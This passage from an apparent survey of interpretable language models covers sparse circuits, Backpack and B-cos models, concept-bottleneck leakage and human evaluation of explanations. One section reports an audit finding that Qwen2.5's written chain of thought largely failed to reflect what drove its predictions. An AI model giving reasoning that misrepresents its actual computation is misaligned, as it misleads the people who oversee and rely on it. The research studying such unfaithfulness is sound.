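Here $L_0$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss with the weight restored only where the rule applies. If these are 2.3400, 2.3404 and 2.3401, the recovery is 0.75. The inverse check restores the weight only where the rule does *not* apply, which should recover almost nothing. A rule passes if its recovery is at least 0.75 and its inverse recovery is at most 0.25. It must also apply to no more than half of all tokens, since a rule that applied to every token would recover the weight's whole effect without explaining it.

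They then retested each rule on text that Gemini had not read. By the strictest measure, a weight counts only if its rule reliably passes across ten separate samples. The table shows the percentage of non-zero weights that passed.

| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model, Python | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
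| Drori's dense model, stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model, mixed text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same stories. Between these two, sparse training raised the strict rate about sixfold. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which does not match either column.

Even in the best model, about 85% of the working weights have no reliable rule. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note that the zero weights, around 98% to 99% of the total, are trivially interpretable, but counting them mostly measures how sparse the model is. The estimated share of weights with reliable rules could be too low, because the rules can test for particular tokens but not for meaning, such as whether a phrase refers to a person. Changing the language model that wrote the rules moved the rates by up to 30 percentage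 points, though the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

A passing rule describes when a weight matters but not what it does. In one neuron that responds to numbers, different incoming weights had rules for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. This detail could help someone edit the model, but describing one neuron takes several such rules.

### Cheaper ways to get sparse parts

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a trained dense model instead of training a sparse one. It replaces each weight matrix $W$ with a product of two sparse matrices, $W\approx AB$. Each unit between $A$ and $B$ connects to a few inputs and a few outputs, so a researcher can trace or remove it separately.

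Converting all 48 attention and neuron-layer matrices of GPT-2 Small to sparse form raised its loss to 3.90, and retraining the non-zero values then lowered it to 3.44. A model trained with sparse weights from the start, with about the same number of non-zero weights, reached 3.45. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for the sparse training. The conversion figure excludes GPT-2's original training, but that training is already done when developers want to explain an existing model. The comparison between the two sparse models doesn't show how much performance GPT-2 lost.

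Another option is to keep the weights dense but limit how many neurons are active. In Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, the main model has 8,192 neurons in each of its five layers, but only the eight strongest can act on any token. They trained 35 small models on children's stories and fitted the loss to the width $M$ and the number of active neurons $K$:

$$L=1.696\,M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015}$$

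By this formula, cutting the active neurons from 64 to eight requires layers only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss constant. However, the full change from dense to sparse required a larger increase, since the main model was eight times as wide as the dense model that matched its loss.

To measure interpretability, they had GPT-4o-mini describe a neuron from examples, then use the description to predict which new passages would activate it. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for the dense model with equal loss, compared with 50% for guessing. For 14 of 15 test prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons preserved at least 95% of the probability of the model's chosen word, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. Each of these circuits explains one prediction, whereas the OpenAI team's circuits have to work for a whole task.

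Dense models may also be less tangled than these comparisons imply. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split a model's internal values into simpler parts. If so, researchers may be able to trace some circuits in models that had no special training, although a sparse set of neurons is not necessarily easy to interpret.

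### Adding up the senses of words

Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, restrict the last step of the computation. Their model learns 16 "sense vectors" for every token in its vocabulary, each a list of numbers that stays the same in every text. To predict the next token, it adds up the sense vectors of the tokens so far:

$$o_i=\sum_{j}\sum_{\ell=1}^{16}\alpha_{\ell ij}\,C(x_j)_\ell,\qquad p(\text{next token})=\mathrm{softmax}(E^\top o_i)$$

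$C(x_j)_\ell$ is sense $\ell$ of token $x_j$, and $\alpha_{\ell ij}$ is its weight in this context. The matrix $E$ turns the sum into a score for every possible next token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A transformer computes the weights from the whole text, but they can't be negative.

Suppose one sense of "food" gives "delicious" a score of 5 and "cold" a score of 4. If its weight after "The food was" is 0.6, it adds 3.0 to the score of "delicious" and 2.4 to that of "cold". In another text the weight might be 0.1, but the sense would still raise both scores in the same 5-to-4 ratio. A user can therefore interpret a sense by listing the words it scores highest. For "science", one sense gives high scores to "fiction" and "fictional", another to "replication" and "citation", and another to "settled".

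Hewitt and colleagues compared Backpacks of three sizes with ordinary transformers, training all six models on the same web text for the same number of steps. Each Backpack contains a transformer the same size as the one it was compared with, plus the sense vectors.

| Parameters, Backpack / transformer | Perplexity on web text | Accuracy on LAMBADA | Accuracy on BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 30 million | 31.5 / 34.4 | 24.7% / 21.3% | 75.6% / 77.8% |
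| 100 / 70 million | 23.5 / 24.5 | 31.6% / 29.7% | 76.2% / 80.4% |
| 170 / 124 million | 20.1 / 20.2 | 37.5% / 34.9% | 76.3% / 81.9% |

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict a word from distant context, and BLiMP tests grammar. The largest Backpack matches its competitor's perplexity, but with 37% more parameters. The Backpacks' lead in perplexity shrank from 2.9 points at the smallest size to 0.1 at the largest, and their deficit on BLiMP grew from 2.2 points to 5.6. A larger Backpack might therefore fall behind in perplexity too, although three small sizes can't establish a trend.

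The fixed senses make some edits simple. Hewitt and colleagues noticed that sense 10 of words such as "nurse" and "CEO" carried gender stereotypes. They measured bias in simple sentences with one profession each, dividing the larger of the probabilities of "he" and "she" by the smaller, so that 1 means no bias. Removing sense 10 from the profession words lowered the Backpack's average ratio from 4.34 to 2.88. A comparable edit to the ordinary transformer lowered its ratio only from 7.02 to 6.72.

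A user can't tell why a sense gets its weight, because an opaque transformer computes it. The sum is also long, with 8,192 terms for a text of 512 tokens, the maximum in these experiments. Hewitt and colleagues say that Backpacks are not inherently interpretable, and that they believe no architecture is.

### Aligning weights with the input

B-cos models, which began in image recognition, change every layer instead of the last step. An ordinary layer multiplies its input $x$ by weights $w$ and adds a constant, the bias $b$. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, remove the bias and replace the multiplication with

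$$\text{B-cos}(x;w)=\hat w^\top x\,\cdot\,|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1}$$

where $\hat w$ is $w$ scaled to length 1, and the cosine measures how closely the input and the weights point in the same direction. With $B=1$ this is an ordinary layer without a bias. Wang and colleagues use $B=1.5$, which penalizes poor alignment. For inputs of length 1 with cosines of 0.9 and 0.3, an ordinary layer gives outputs of 0.9 and 0.3, a ratio of three. The B-cos layer gives 0.85 and 0.16, a ratio of about five. Training therefore favours weights that closely match the patterns relevant to the task.

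For any particular text, every layer then acts as a multiplication, and the whole network reduces to a single one. Its output is a sum of contributions from the individual tokens, with nothing left over:

$$f(x)=\sum_i W_i(x)\,x_i$$

In the running example, the score for "negative" might be the sum of +1.2 from "cold", −0.9 from "kind" and +0.3 from "but". A linear classifier on word counts also adds up a contribution from each word, but here the weights $W_i(x)$ depend on the whole text, so "cold" need not always count as a complaint. Replacing "cold" with "warm" would therefore change all the weights, so a user can't infer the new score from these contributions.

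Despite the name, Wang and colleagues tested classifiers rather than models that write text. They converted BERT to the new layers and fine-tuned it with the same settings as an ordinary BERT. Accuracy was about one percentage point lower on news topics and hate speech, and 4.2 points lower on IMDB film reviews. Both versions started from the same pretrained model, so these differences are a fair estimate of the performance gap. But the contributions identified influential words slightly better than LIME did on the same model. Hiding the top-ranked words in IMDB reviews lowered the probability of the predicted label by 75 points on average, compared with 70 for the words LIME ranked highest.

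### Readers of circuits and readers of explanations

B-cos results can be compared with those of other classifiers because they include accuracy and the words behind a label. The sparse models and Backpacks can't be placed on the same frontier, because their performance is measured by loss or perplexity, and the sparse models' interpretability is measured by a count of edges or a pass rate for rules. There is no common scale for comparing a circuit of nine edges with a bottleneck of 12 concepts or a quotation of three words.

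Circuit explanations are also more useful to researchers than to lay users. The OpenAI team spent about one researcher-day on each of the three circuits it explained by hand, and all three concern small decisions in Python code. That effort makes sense if the aim is to evaluate, predict or control a model's behaviour, the purposes that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives for studying a model's internal mechanisms. The bracket circuit, for example, revealed an error before anyone had observed it. A lay user, such as the customer refused a phone contract, could do little with a list of neurons and attention heads.

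A shared scale would need a test that suits both kinds of reader, such as how well people can predict a model's output from what they see. None of these circuit studies ran such a test with people, and a language model that matches descriptions to neurons is not a substitute for a lay user.

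## Tests of whether the explanation matches the computation

A small performance gap between an interpretable model and an opaque one proves little if the interpretable model's explanation is wrong. A small gap can even be a warning sign, because a constrained model can catch up by getting around its constraint. In a leaky concept bottleneck, for example, the concept scores carry information about the label beyond the concepts they are supposed to represent. This raises accuracy on the benchmark even though the explanation gets worse.

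### Deleting words to test a rationale

Two common measures of faithfulness come from ERASER, a benchmark for models that give rationales, which DeYoung and colleagues released in 2020. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the predicted label given the full text $x$, $p(R)$ its probability given only the rationale $R$, and $p(x\setminus R)$ its probability given the text without the rationale. Then

$$\text{sufficiency}=p(x)-p(R),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x\setminus R)$$

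Suppose a classifier gives "The food was cold but the staff were kind" a 0.90 probability of being negative, and the rationale is "food was cold". With only those three words as input, the probability falls to 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.05. Despite the name, a low sufficiency score is good, because little was lost by dropping the other words. With only the remaining words, the probability falls to 0.30, so comprehensiveness is 0.60. A high score is good here because it shows that the prediction depended on the rationale.

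A rationale can pass the sufficiency test and fail the comprehensiveness test. If a review mentions cold food three times, quoting one mention may be sufficient, but deleting it changes the prediction little because the other two remain. Quoting the whole review gets a perfect sufficiency score of zero and usually a high comprehensiveness score, so scores are comparable only between rationales of similar length. In a select-then-predict model, sufficiency is zero by design because the predictor receives only the rationale.

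The meaning of a good sufficiency score is also unclear. Kamp and colleagues computed sufficiency for human rationales on six datasets. They expected models to learn more easily to identify rationales with good scores, and to benefit more from training that directed their attention to those rationales. The results supported neither expectation. They conclude that sufficiency mainly reflects the effect of the surrounding words. In the running example, "kind" pulls the prediction towards positive, so removing it could raise the probability of "negative" above 0.90. The rationale "food was cold" would then have a negative sufficiency score, which looks very good, even though the rationale omits a word the classifier used.

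### Inputs the model never saw

Deleting "food was cold" leaves "The but the staff were kind", which is ungrammatical, so the fall from 0.90 to 0.30 may be partly due to the broken text. Kamp and colleagues got similar scores whether they deleted words or replaced each one with a mask symbol. This is only mildly reassuring, because if a classifier was trained on complete reviews, a row of masks may be as different from its training data as a gap.

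One response is to hide random words in some of the training reviews, so that the classifier also learns from incomplete texts like those in the test. Steerling-8B already trains on masked text because it is a diffusion model. But an existing classifier must be retrained, and the test then describes the retrained model, not the original.

Another approach is to delete the supposedly important words from the whole dataset and train a new model on the rest. If accuracy falls, the words mattered. But the new model can learn to use other cues, such as "sent it back", so accuracy might hardly fall even if the original model relied entirely on "cold". Select-then-predict models largely avoid the problem, because their predictors are trained on fragments from the start.

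### Why measures of faithfulness disagree

Even with ideal inputs, different measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves this with an artificial input of four features, which can be thought of as words. Deleting each word on its own lowers the probability of the label by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, respectively. Three explanations give the words different weights, and three measures score the explanations. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness treat the two highest-weighted words as the rationale, while infidelity here tests how well the weights predict the effect of each single deletion.

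| Explanation | Top two words | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | first, second | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| B | second, third | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| C | third, fourth | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

A different explanation scores best on each measure. Explanation A exactly predicts the effect of deleting any one word, but scores worst on the other two measures because the words interact. The first word matters a great deal when the other three are present but little when only the second is. This constructed case shows that the measures can conflict, but not how often they do.

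Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct eight measures in a common form and find that they differ in which altered inputs they use, which response they count as favourable, and how they combine the results. In their view, these differences are not mainly measurement error. The explanation "food was cold" can mean that the label depends on these words or that these words are enough to produce it, and one can be true while the other is false. A developer therefore has to decide what the explanation is supposed to mean before choosing a measure.

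The notices that American lenders must send to people they refuse credit illustrate the choice. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. A method based on SHAP splits the joint effect equally, giving each of the first two factors 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. This division of responsibility is consistent, but it would mislead an applicant looking for an error to correct, because correcting either of the interacting factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice.

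The analysis covers tests that change the input and observe the output. Shanklin and colleagues mention another possible standard, on which an explanation is faithful if the model's internal computation uses what the explanation describes. Interpretable architectures aim to meet this standard, but their explanations can still be wrong because a component used in the computation may not represent what its label suggests.

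### Selectors that give away the label

The selector in a select-then-predict model reads the whole review, so it can infer the label and encode it in the words it selects. In an extreme case, it might select "the" from every negative review and "was" from every positive one. The predictor would learn this code and could be highly accurate. The selected words would not explain why a review was classified as negative or positive, even though they were the predictor's only input.

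A less obvious version can produce rationales that look sensible. The running example contains evidence for both labels, so the selector can classify the review first, then pass on "food was cold" if the label is negative or "staff were kind" if it is positive. The selector has then done the hard part of the decision, weighing the complaint against the praise, and the rationale doesn't show any of it.

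Sufficiency can't detect either problem, since it is zero by design. A better check is to have a person who doesn't know the label choose the words, then see whether the predictor still works. A predictor that had learned the code would fail on "food was cold". The FRESH method removes the incentive to develop a code, because its word-scoring model isn't trained to help the second classifier. The subtler problem remains, because the words still come from a classifier that has processed the full text and predicted a label.

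Shanklin and colleagues cite Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal that an explanation should be faithful to the chain of causes that people infer from it. This standard applies to both cases. A person who sees "food was cold" beside the label "negative" assumes that the phrase led to the label. If the model produced the label first and then selected a phrase to match, the explanation fails the standard.

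### Leakage in concept scores

A concept score leaks when it carries information beyond what its name covers. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as accuracy above the best possible from the true concepts:

$$\Lambda=\max\big(\text{accuracy of the model}-\text{best accuracy from true concepts},\;0\big)$$

The researchers measured leakage on small pictures of clothing, using eight concepts such as "tops" and "shoes". These concepts can't distinguish a T-shirt from a pullover, so even a classifier given the correct value of every concept is right only 60% of the time. An ordinary concept bottleneck was 91.2% accurate, which is 31 points of leakage. An opaque model scored 92.7%, so the bottleneck would have looked very successful if judged only by the performance gap. Its concept accuracy of 96.7% didn't reveal the leakage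 either. Replacing the model's concept scores with the correct values did, because accuracy then fell to about 60%.

Leakage disappeared by this measure when the prediction for each type of clothing could depend only on the concepts relevant to it. Accuracy dropped to 57%, close to the accuracy the concepts could support.

The definition misses leakage in any model that stays below the ceiling. If food and service allow at most 92.5% accuracy on a set of reviews, a classifier that often misjudges the food but makes up for it with hidden information about tone might score 90% and count as free of leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, therefore measure information and not accuracy. For concept $i$, with true value $c_i$ and learned score $\hat c_i$, their main measure is

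$$\text{CTL}_i=\max\left(0,\;\frac{I(\hat c_i;Y)-I(c_i;Y)}{H(Y)}\right)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information and $H(Y)$ is the total uncertainty about the label. If knowing the true quality of the food removes 40% of the uncertainty about a review's label and knowing the learned food score removes 70%, the leakage is 0.3. A second measure captures how much information a concept's score carries about other concepts, as when a food score also reflects the service.

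Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models with nearly identical accuracy. In one pair, which classified computer-generated shapes, both models predicted the concepts and the labels perfectly. They differed only in how heavily training weighted the concepts. When the researchers inserted the true concept values, one model stayed at the accuracy expected of a leak-free model and the other fell 67 percentage points below it. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the main leakage measure and this kind of drop ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

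Giving the concepts more weight in training reduced leakage but never eliminated it in models with continuous scores, and too much weight harmed performance on the main task. An incomplete list of concepts also makes leakage more likely. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a local tissue sample. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not on the list, so the model may learn to encode clues about spread in another score, such as tumour grade. If it does, a doctor who corrects the grade changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

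Replacing continuous scores with yes-or-no answers leaves less room for hidden information. Parisini and colleagues treat such models as free of leakage if the two parts are trained independently, because the label layer is never trained on the network's own scores. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that yes-or-no scores can also leak, though less. It defines leakage as the information about the label that remains in the scores once the true concepts are known. This measure worked in most of its simulations, but it sometimes came out negative, which is impossible for a quantity of information, so small estimates of leakage need caution.

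Leakage can be higher or lower with concept labels from another AI model than with human labels. Debole and colleagues tested how well a simple classifier could predict the task label from the concepts that should be least relevant to it. Their leakage score, from 0 to 1, measures how much better the classifier did with the learned concepts than with the true ones. On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to predict gender, every model had an F1 of at least 0.95. Leakage was 0.41 with human concept labels and between 0.42 and 0.99 with machine labels. On photographs of birds, leakage was 0.10 with human labels and at most 0.02 with machine labels.

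A score can also fail to match its name without leaking. Barbiero and colleagues propose testing this directly by changing the input so that the concept clearly increases, then checking whether the score increases too. They tested three vision-language models, which developers often use to label concepts, on images of digits in increasingly deep red. The models often ranked the images incorrectly, and two of them could change their answer when the same two images swapped places. For text, one could replace "cold" with "ice-cold and inedible" and check whether the food score falls.

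All these experiments used images or artificial data, but the test with true concept values also works for text. When Tan and colleagues replaced a restaurant classifier's concept scores with the correct ones, accuracy rose, which is evidence against severe leakage. However, Parisini and colleagues found that although a fall in accuracy reliably indicates leakage, a rise doesn't reliably rule it out. The film-genre result for CB-LLM gives more reason to suspect leakage, because that classifier was accurate despite its poor concept scores.

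### Residuals that take over the prediction

A model with a residual has no need to hide information in a concept score, since the unnamed channel can carry it openly. The danger, already visible in Barbiero and colleagues' small language models, is that the channel takes over. To measure how far this has happened, Kalampalikis and colleagues calculate the concepts' share of the model's total predictive contribution:

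$$\text{CCI}=\frac{\phi_c}{\phi_c+\phi_r}$$

The contributions of the concepts, $\phi_c$, and of the residual, $\phi_r$, are Shapley values, which SHAP also uses to divide credit. A CCI near 1 means the label depends almost entirely on the concepts, while near 0 a user can edit every concept without changing the label.

To raise the concepts' share, Kalampalikis and colleagues switched off the whole residual at random during training, so the model had to learn to work without it. Switching it off more often increased the share and made corrections to the concepts more effective. On the clothing pictures with eight concepts, the model still reached 92.4% accuracy, about the same as the opaque model. Its residual varied mostly for types of clothing that the concepts can't separate, such as T-shirts and shirts, and stayed almost constant for trousers and dresses, which the concepts identify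 by themselves. The residual had therefore not replaced the concepts, but much of the accuracy still depended on it. Without it, a version of the same model was right only 57% of the time.

### A defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as harmful. Real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete, so a model without leakage will be too inaccurate for many uses. The paper calls leakage "benign" if it supplies the information about the label that the concepts miss, and if the information about each concept stays in the part of the model that a user edits.

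Espinosa Zarlenga encourages benign leakage with an additional training loss. During training, the true concept values $c$ replace the model's own, and the model is penalized if it then predicts the wrong label:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{int}}=\mathbb E\big[\mathcal L_y\big(f(g(x\mid C:=c)),\,y\big)\big]$$

Here $g$ computes from the input both the concepts and any leaked information, and $f$ uses both to compute the label. The loss trains the model to respond correctly to a correction while keeping whatever else it has learned from the input.

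The main experiment classified photographs of birds using 22 concepts. The leaky model, which had 500 unnamed units in addition to the concepts, was 73.3% accurate. The comparison model, which had only the concepts and whose two parts were trained independently, was 47.6% accurate. The two models detected the concepts about equally well, and the leaky model gained more from corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five units with the largest weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same in both models, almost as many as in two concept-only models trained from different random starts (4.5). Without the additional loss, the overlap was only 2.0.

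This refutes the claim that leakage always makes a model unresponsive to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga also acknowledges that some leaky models stop responding when the list of concepts is incomplete, and the additional loss repaired them. The evidence on interpretability is weaker. The five largest weights can be nearly the same while hundreds of smaller ones determine the result. For example, five concepts that contribute 1.0 each add 5 to a score, but 500 units that contribute 0.02 each add 10. Also, because the leaky model led by almost 26 points, it must have been right and the concept-only model wrong on at least a quarter of the photographs. For many of those photographs, the concepts can't be the whole explanation.

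Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful and that, with an incomplete list of concepts, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. The second point confuses explaining why a bird belongs to a certain species with explaining the model's prediction. A pure bottleneck may not be able to do the first, but its concept scores determine its prediction, even when that prediction is wrong, so a user can find the error by reading the scores. In the leaky model, the scores may look right while the prediction depends on something else.

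The paper's best example also keeps its extra information in a separate channel, so it is a model with a residual. This is easier to defend than a food score that has tone hidden in it, because a user can see how much the unnamed units contributed. With the additional loss, models with leaky concept scores also responded to corrections, but this doesn't prove that the scores measure what their names suggest. The defence works for a user who only wants accurate labels and a way to correct them, but it is much weaker for someone who has to justify a decision by citing the scores.

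### An audit of Steerling-8B

Barbiero and colleagues examined how many of Steerling-8B's roughly 33,000 named concepts affect the next token. They measured how the model's concept-based internal state responds to small changes in the input, and how much of that response the strongest $K$ concepts accounted for. Their violation score ranges from 0, when those concepts account for all of the response, to 1, when they account for none.

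The score fell below 0.1 at about 500 concepts, or 1.5% of the list. By this calculation, predictions depended almost entirely on about 500 named concepts. But the calculation left out the 101,000 unknown concepts, so it doesn't show how much of the full prediction the named concepts supply.

Because 500 concepts are still hard for a person to inspect, the team then switched off all but the 16 strongest. The prediction now depended on exactly those 16, and for $K$ up to 16 the violation score followed

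$$\sqrt{1-\frac{K}{16}}$$

With eight of the 16 concepts, for example, the score is 0.71, although half of the response is accounted for. Cutting the list to 16 also hurt the model's predictions. Barbiero and colleagues don't report by how much, but they say they would not recommend the setting for practical use. This experiment therefore gives no sign that Steerling can keep its normal performance with an explanation short enough to read.

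### Explanations that a model writes itself

The main alternative to an interpretable architecture is to ask an opaque language model to explain its answers. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out reasoning in ordinary language along with its answer. This requires no special training or list of concepts, and anyone can read the reasoning, but the answer may not depend on it.

Barbiero and colleagues applied their violation score to Qwen2.5, an open-weight language model. They repeatedly prompted it for a prediction with a chain of thought and compared how the prediction and the reasoning responded to small changes in the model's internal state. The score was consistently above 0.8. If the square of the score is the share left unexplained, as in the 16-concept case, the written reasoning accounted for at most 36% of the prediction's response to these changes. They conclude that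 the information behind the next token was largely independent of that in the explanation, which is consistent with earlier findings that such explanations can be unfaithful.

The comparison with Steerling's score of less than 0.1 is not quite fair, because Steerling's concepts are part of its internal state, which the audit measured directly, whereas a chain of thought is text that the model produces. The test also didn't alter the reasoning to see whether the answer changed. A model that writes its reasoning first takes that text as input before it answers, so an early mistake could still affect the answer. The result is good evidence that one can't assume a chain of thought is faithful, but it comes from a single model well behind the best current ones, so it doesn't establish how faithful their reasoning is.

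There is also no agreed way to measure the faithfulness of written explanations. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on six benchmarks, using prompts that contained worked examples with explanations. They ranked the models' own explanations by two recent measures of faithfulness and used either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked ones. The two measures' rankings differed substantially, so the choice of measure changed which examples went into the prompt. Choosing the most faithful explanations improved accuracy slightly on average, but could also reduce it, depending on the measure, task and model.

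The experiment by Dhaini and colleagues also shows that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Their examples were questions that the model had answered wrongly. They gave it the correct answer and had it write a new explanation. On average, this helped more than the explanation it had written for its wrong answer. Explanations written by a different language model often worked well too. None of these explanations could describe how the model had reached its original answer, yet they improved later answers. A clear and helpful explanation is therefore no evidence that the model computed its answer the way the explanation describes.

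Kamp and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Fayyaz and colleagues in which post-hoc scores for individual words were more faithful than explanations that language models gave when prompted. A concept bottleneck has an advantage over both because a user can edit a concept's score and the label will respond through a known weight. This advantage holds only if the score measures the concept it is named after and no residual outweighs it. Written reasoning can cover points that no list of concepts includes, so it is attractive where the lists are weakest, but readers have no comparable way to check which sentences the answer depended on.

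## Studies in which people rate explanations or predict the model

An explanation can be entirely faithful and still mean nothing to the reader. To find out whether explanations help, researchers have to test them on people. The simplest method is to ask people to rate, for example, how clear an explanation is or how much it makes them trust the model. A stricter method is to give people a task they can fail, such as predicting the model's output.

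### Trust and warranted trust

A high trust rating is a good result only if the model is trustworthy. Jacovi and colleagues, in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), distinguish trust from warranted trust. In their account, a person trusts a model to do something specific, called a contract. For a review classifier, the contract might be to find complaints about food. The trust is warranted if it comes from the model's ability to keep that contract.

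Suppose a restaurant manager trusts the classifier because its explanations are well written. If the developer replaces it with one that misses half the complaints but gives equally well-written explanations, the manager will trust the new one just as much. The manager's trust in the first classifier was unwarranted even though that classifier worked well, because the trust didn't depend on how the classifier behaved.

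According to the review *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), research suggests that trust should match what a system can do, which reduces the risk of trusting it too much or too little. An explanation that makes people trust a poor model less is a success by this standard, although it would score low in a study that only asks about trust.

### What people rated

Rajagopal and colleagues had 14 computer science graduate students judge explanations for 50 sentences from film reviews. The students compared SELFEXPLAIN's phrases with the output of two post-hoc methods, one that scores input words and one that finds influential training examples. For each sentence, they saw the text, the correct label, the predicted label and the explanations, but not which method had produced each explanation.

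The students judged whether the explanation adequately justified the prediction, and SELFEXPLAIN had a gain of 32% on this question. They also chose the explanation they found easiest to understand, and SELFEXPLAIN led the next-best method by 29%. SELFEXPLAIN also scored highest when they rated from 1 to 5 how much trust each explanation gave them.

Cao and colleagues used a similar design to evaluate PEACH, their decision trees with word clouds. For 75 texts from four datasets, 26 computer science students compared PEACH with LIME and with Anchor, another post-hoc method, and chose the approach they trusted more. They preferred PEACH in 84.6% to 96.1% of comparisons, depending on the dataset and the rival method, and most of the rest were ties. The students also agreed strongly with one another.

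This is a large margin, but the explanations differed in format as well as content. PEACH shows a path through a tree with a picture at every step, and several judges said they liked seeing the whole decision process. A list of word scores looks sparse by comparison. The study can't determine how much of the preference came from the display and how much from the quality of the information in it.

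Guide Labs tested the names of its concepts, using a design that makes it harder for people simply to approve what they see. As *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes, the team first listed the words that are unusually common in passages with a given concept $c$. It ranked each word $w$ by its lift:

$$\text{lift}(w,c)=\frac{P(w\mid c)}{P(w)}$$

If "lukewarm" makes up 0.2% of the words in passages about restaurant complaints and 0.001% of all words, its lift is 200.

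In the first phase, nine people saw only these lists, for 100 concepts. They named each list themselves and rated how clearly its words formed a single concept. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, a borderline case in 27% and mostly noise in 17%. In the second phase, which covered 34 concepts, eight people rated how well several names fitted a list, without knowing where each name came from.

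| Source of the name | Average fit, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Guide Labs' library | 3.98 |
| People in the first phase | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the library's subject hierarchy | 2.08 |

The raters gave the wrong names low scores, so they did not just approve anything plausible. The library's names also did better than names that people had written from the same words. This is good evidence that the library's names describe real patterns in the text. But the raters never saw Steerling-8B's predictions, so the study doesn't test whether the model uses a concept in the way its name suggests.

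In their study of ECO-Concept, Sun and colleagues added a task with a right answer. Participants saw four highlighted texts, three of which had activated the same concept, and had to find the odd one out. With ECO-Concept's concepts, they succeeded 70% to 90% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 25% for guessing. They did better with ECO-Concept than with any of the three rival methods on all seven datasets. People can fail this test if a concept has no consistent meaning, so it is more informative than a rating of clarity. Like the Guide Labs study, though, it tests the concepts and not the predictions.

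### Why ratings measure plausibility

Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), distinguishes between an explanation's plausibility, faithfulness, and utility (whether it helps people achieve a goal). Ratings can't detect whether a persuasive explanation is faithful, because raters see the text, the label and the explanation, but not the model's computation.

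For the review about cold food and kind staff, most judges would prefer an explanation that highlights "cold", even though the classifier has learned to rely on "but". They would discover that this explanation is false only if they saw the classifier fail, for example by labelling "The food was simple but wonderful" as negative.

The judges in these studies saw only a narrow range of the models' behavior. The PEACH study used only texts for which the compared methods gave the same prediction. This kept the judges from choosing the method with the better prediction, but it also hid the cases in which the models behaved differently. SELFEXPLAIN's judges saw the correct labels, but the model is about 95% accurate on this task, so a random sample of 50 sentences would contain only two or three errors. The judges also couldn't edit a sentence to see whether the model's prediction changed.

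In both SELFEXPLAIN and PEACH, the parts that people rated highly do not determine the label. SELFEXPLAIN's phrases are side outputs, and PEACH's word clouds describe the texts at each branch after the tree is complete. The ratings would have been the same if the explanations had been used to compute the label. They show that people can read the explanations, which is necessary for an explanation to be useful, but they provide no evidence that people's trust is warranted.

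### Predicting what the model will do

Forward simulation tests understanding more directly. A person reads a text and an explanation and predicts the model's output, not the correct label. Someone who understands the classifier that relies on "but" should predict "negative" for "The food was simple but wonderful", even though the review is positive.

Accuracy in this test means little without a control group or condition in which people see no explanations. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly, a careful reader who knows nothing about the classifier can match its output on those 90 by giving the correct label each time. A score of 90% with explanations would then show no benefit. Researchers can make the test harder by using equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, so that the same reader scores only 50%.

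The other danger is that the explanation gives away the answer. If it contains the words "clearly a negative review", everybody will predict "negative" without learning how the model will treat the next review. Retrieved phrases can do the same less obviously. For a mixed film review, SELFEXPLAIN predicted "positive" and retrieved "spell binding fun" from the training data. A person can guess the predicted label from that phrase without reading the review. In one of Rajagopal and colleagues' checks, labels computed from the retrieved phrases alone matched the model's own labels perfectly.

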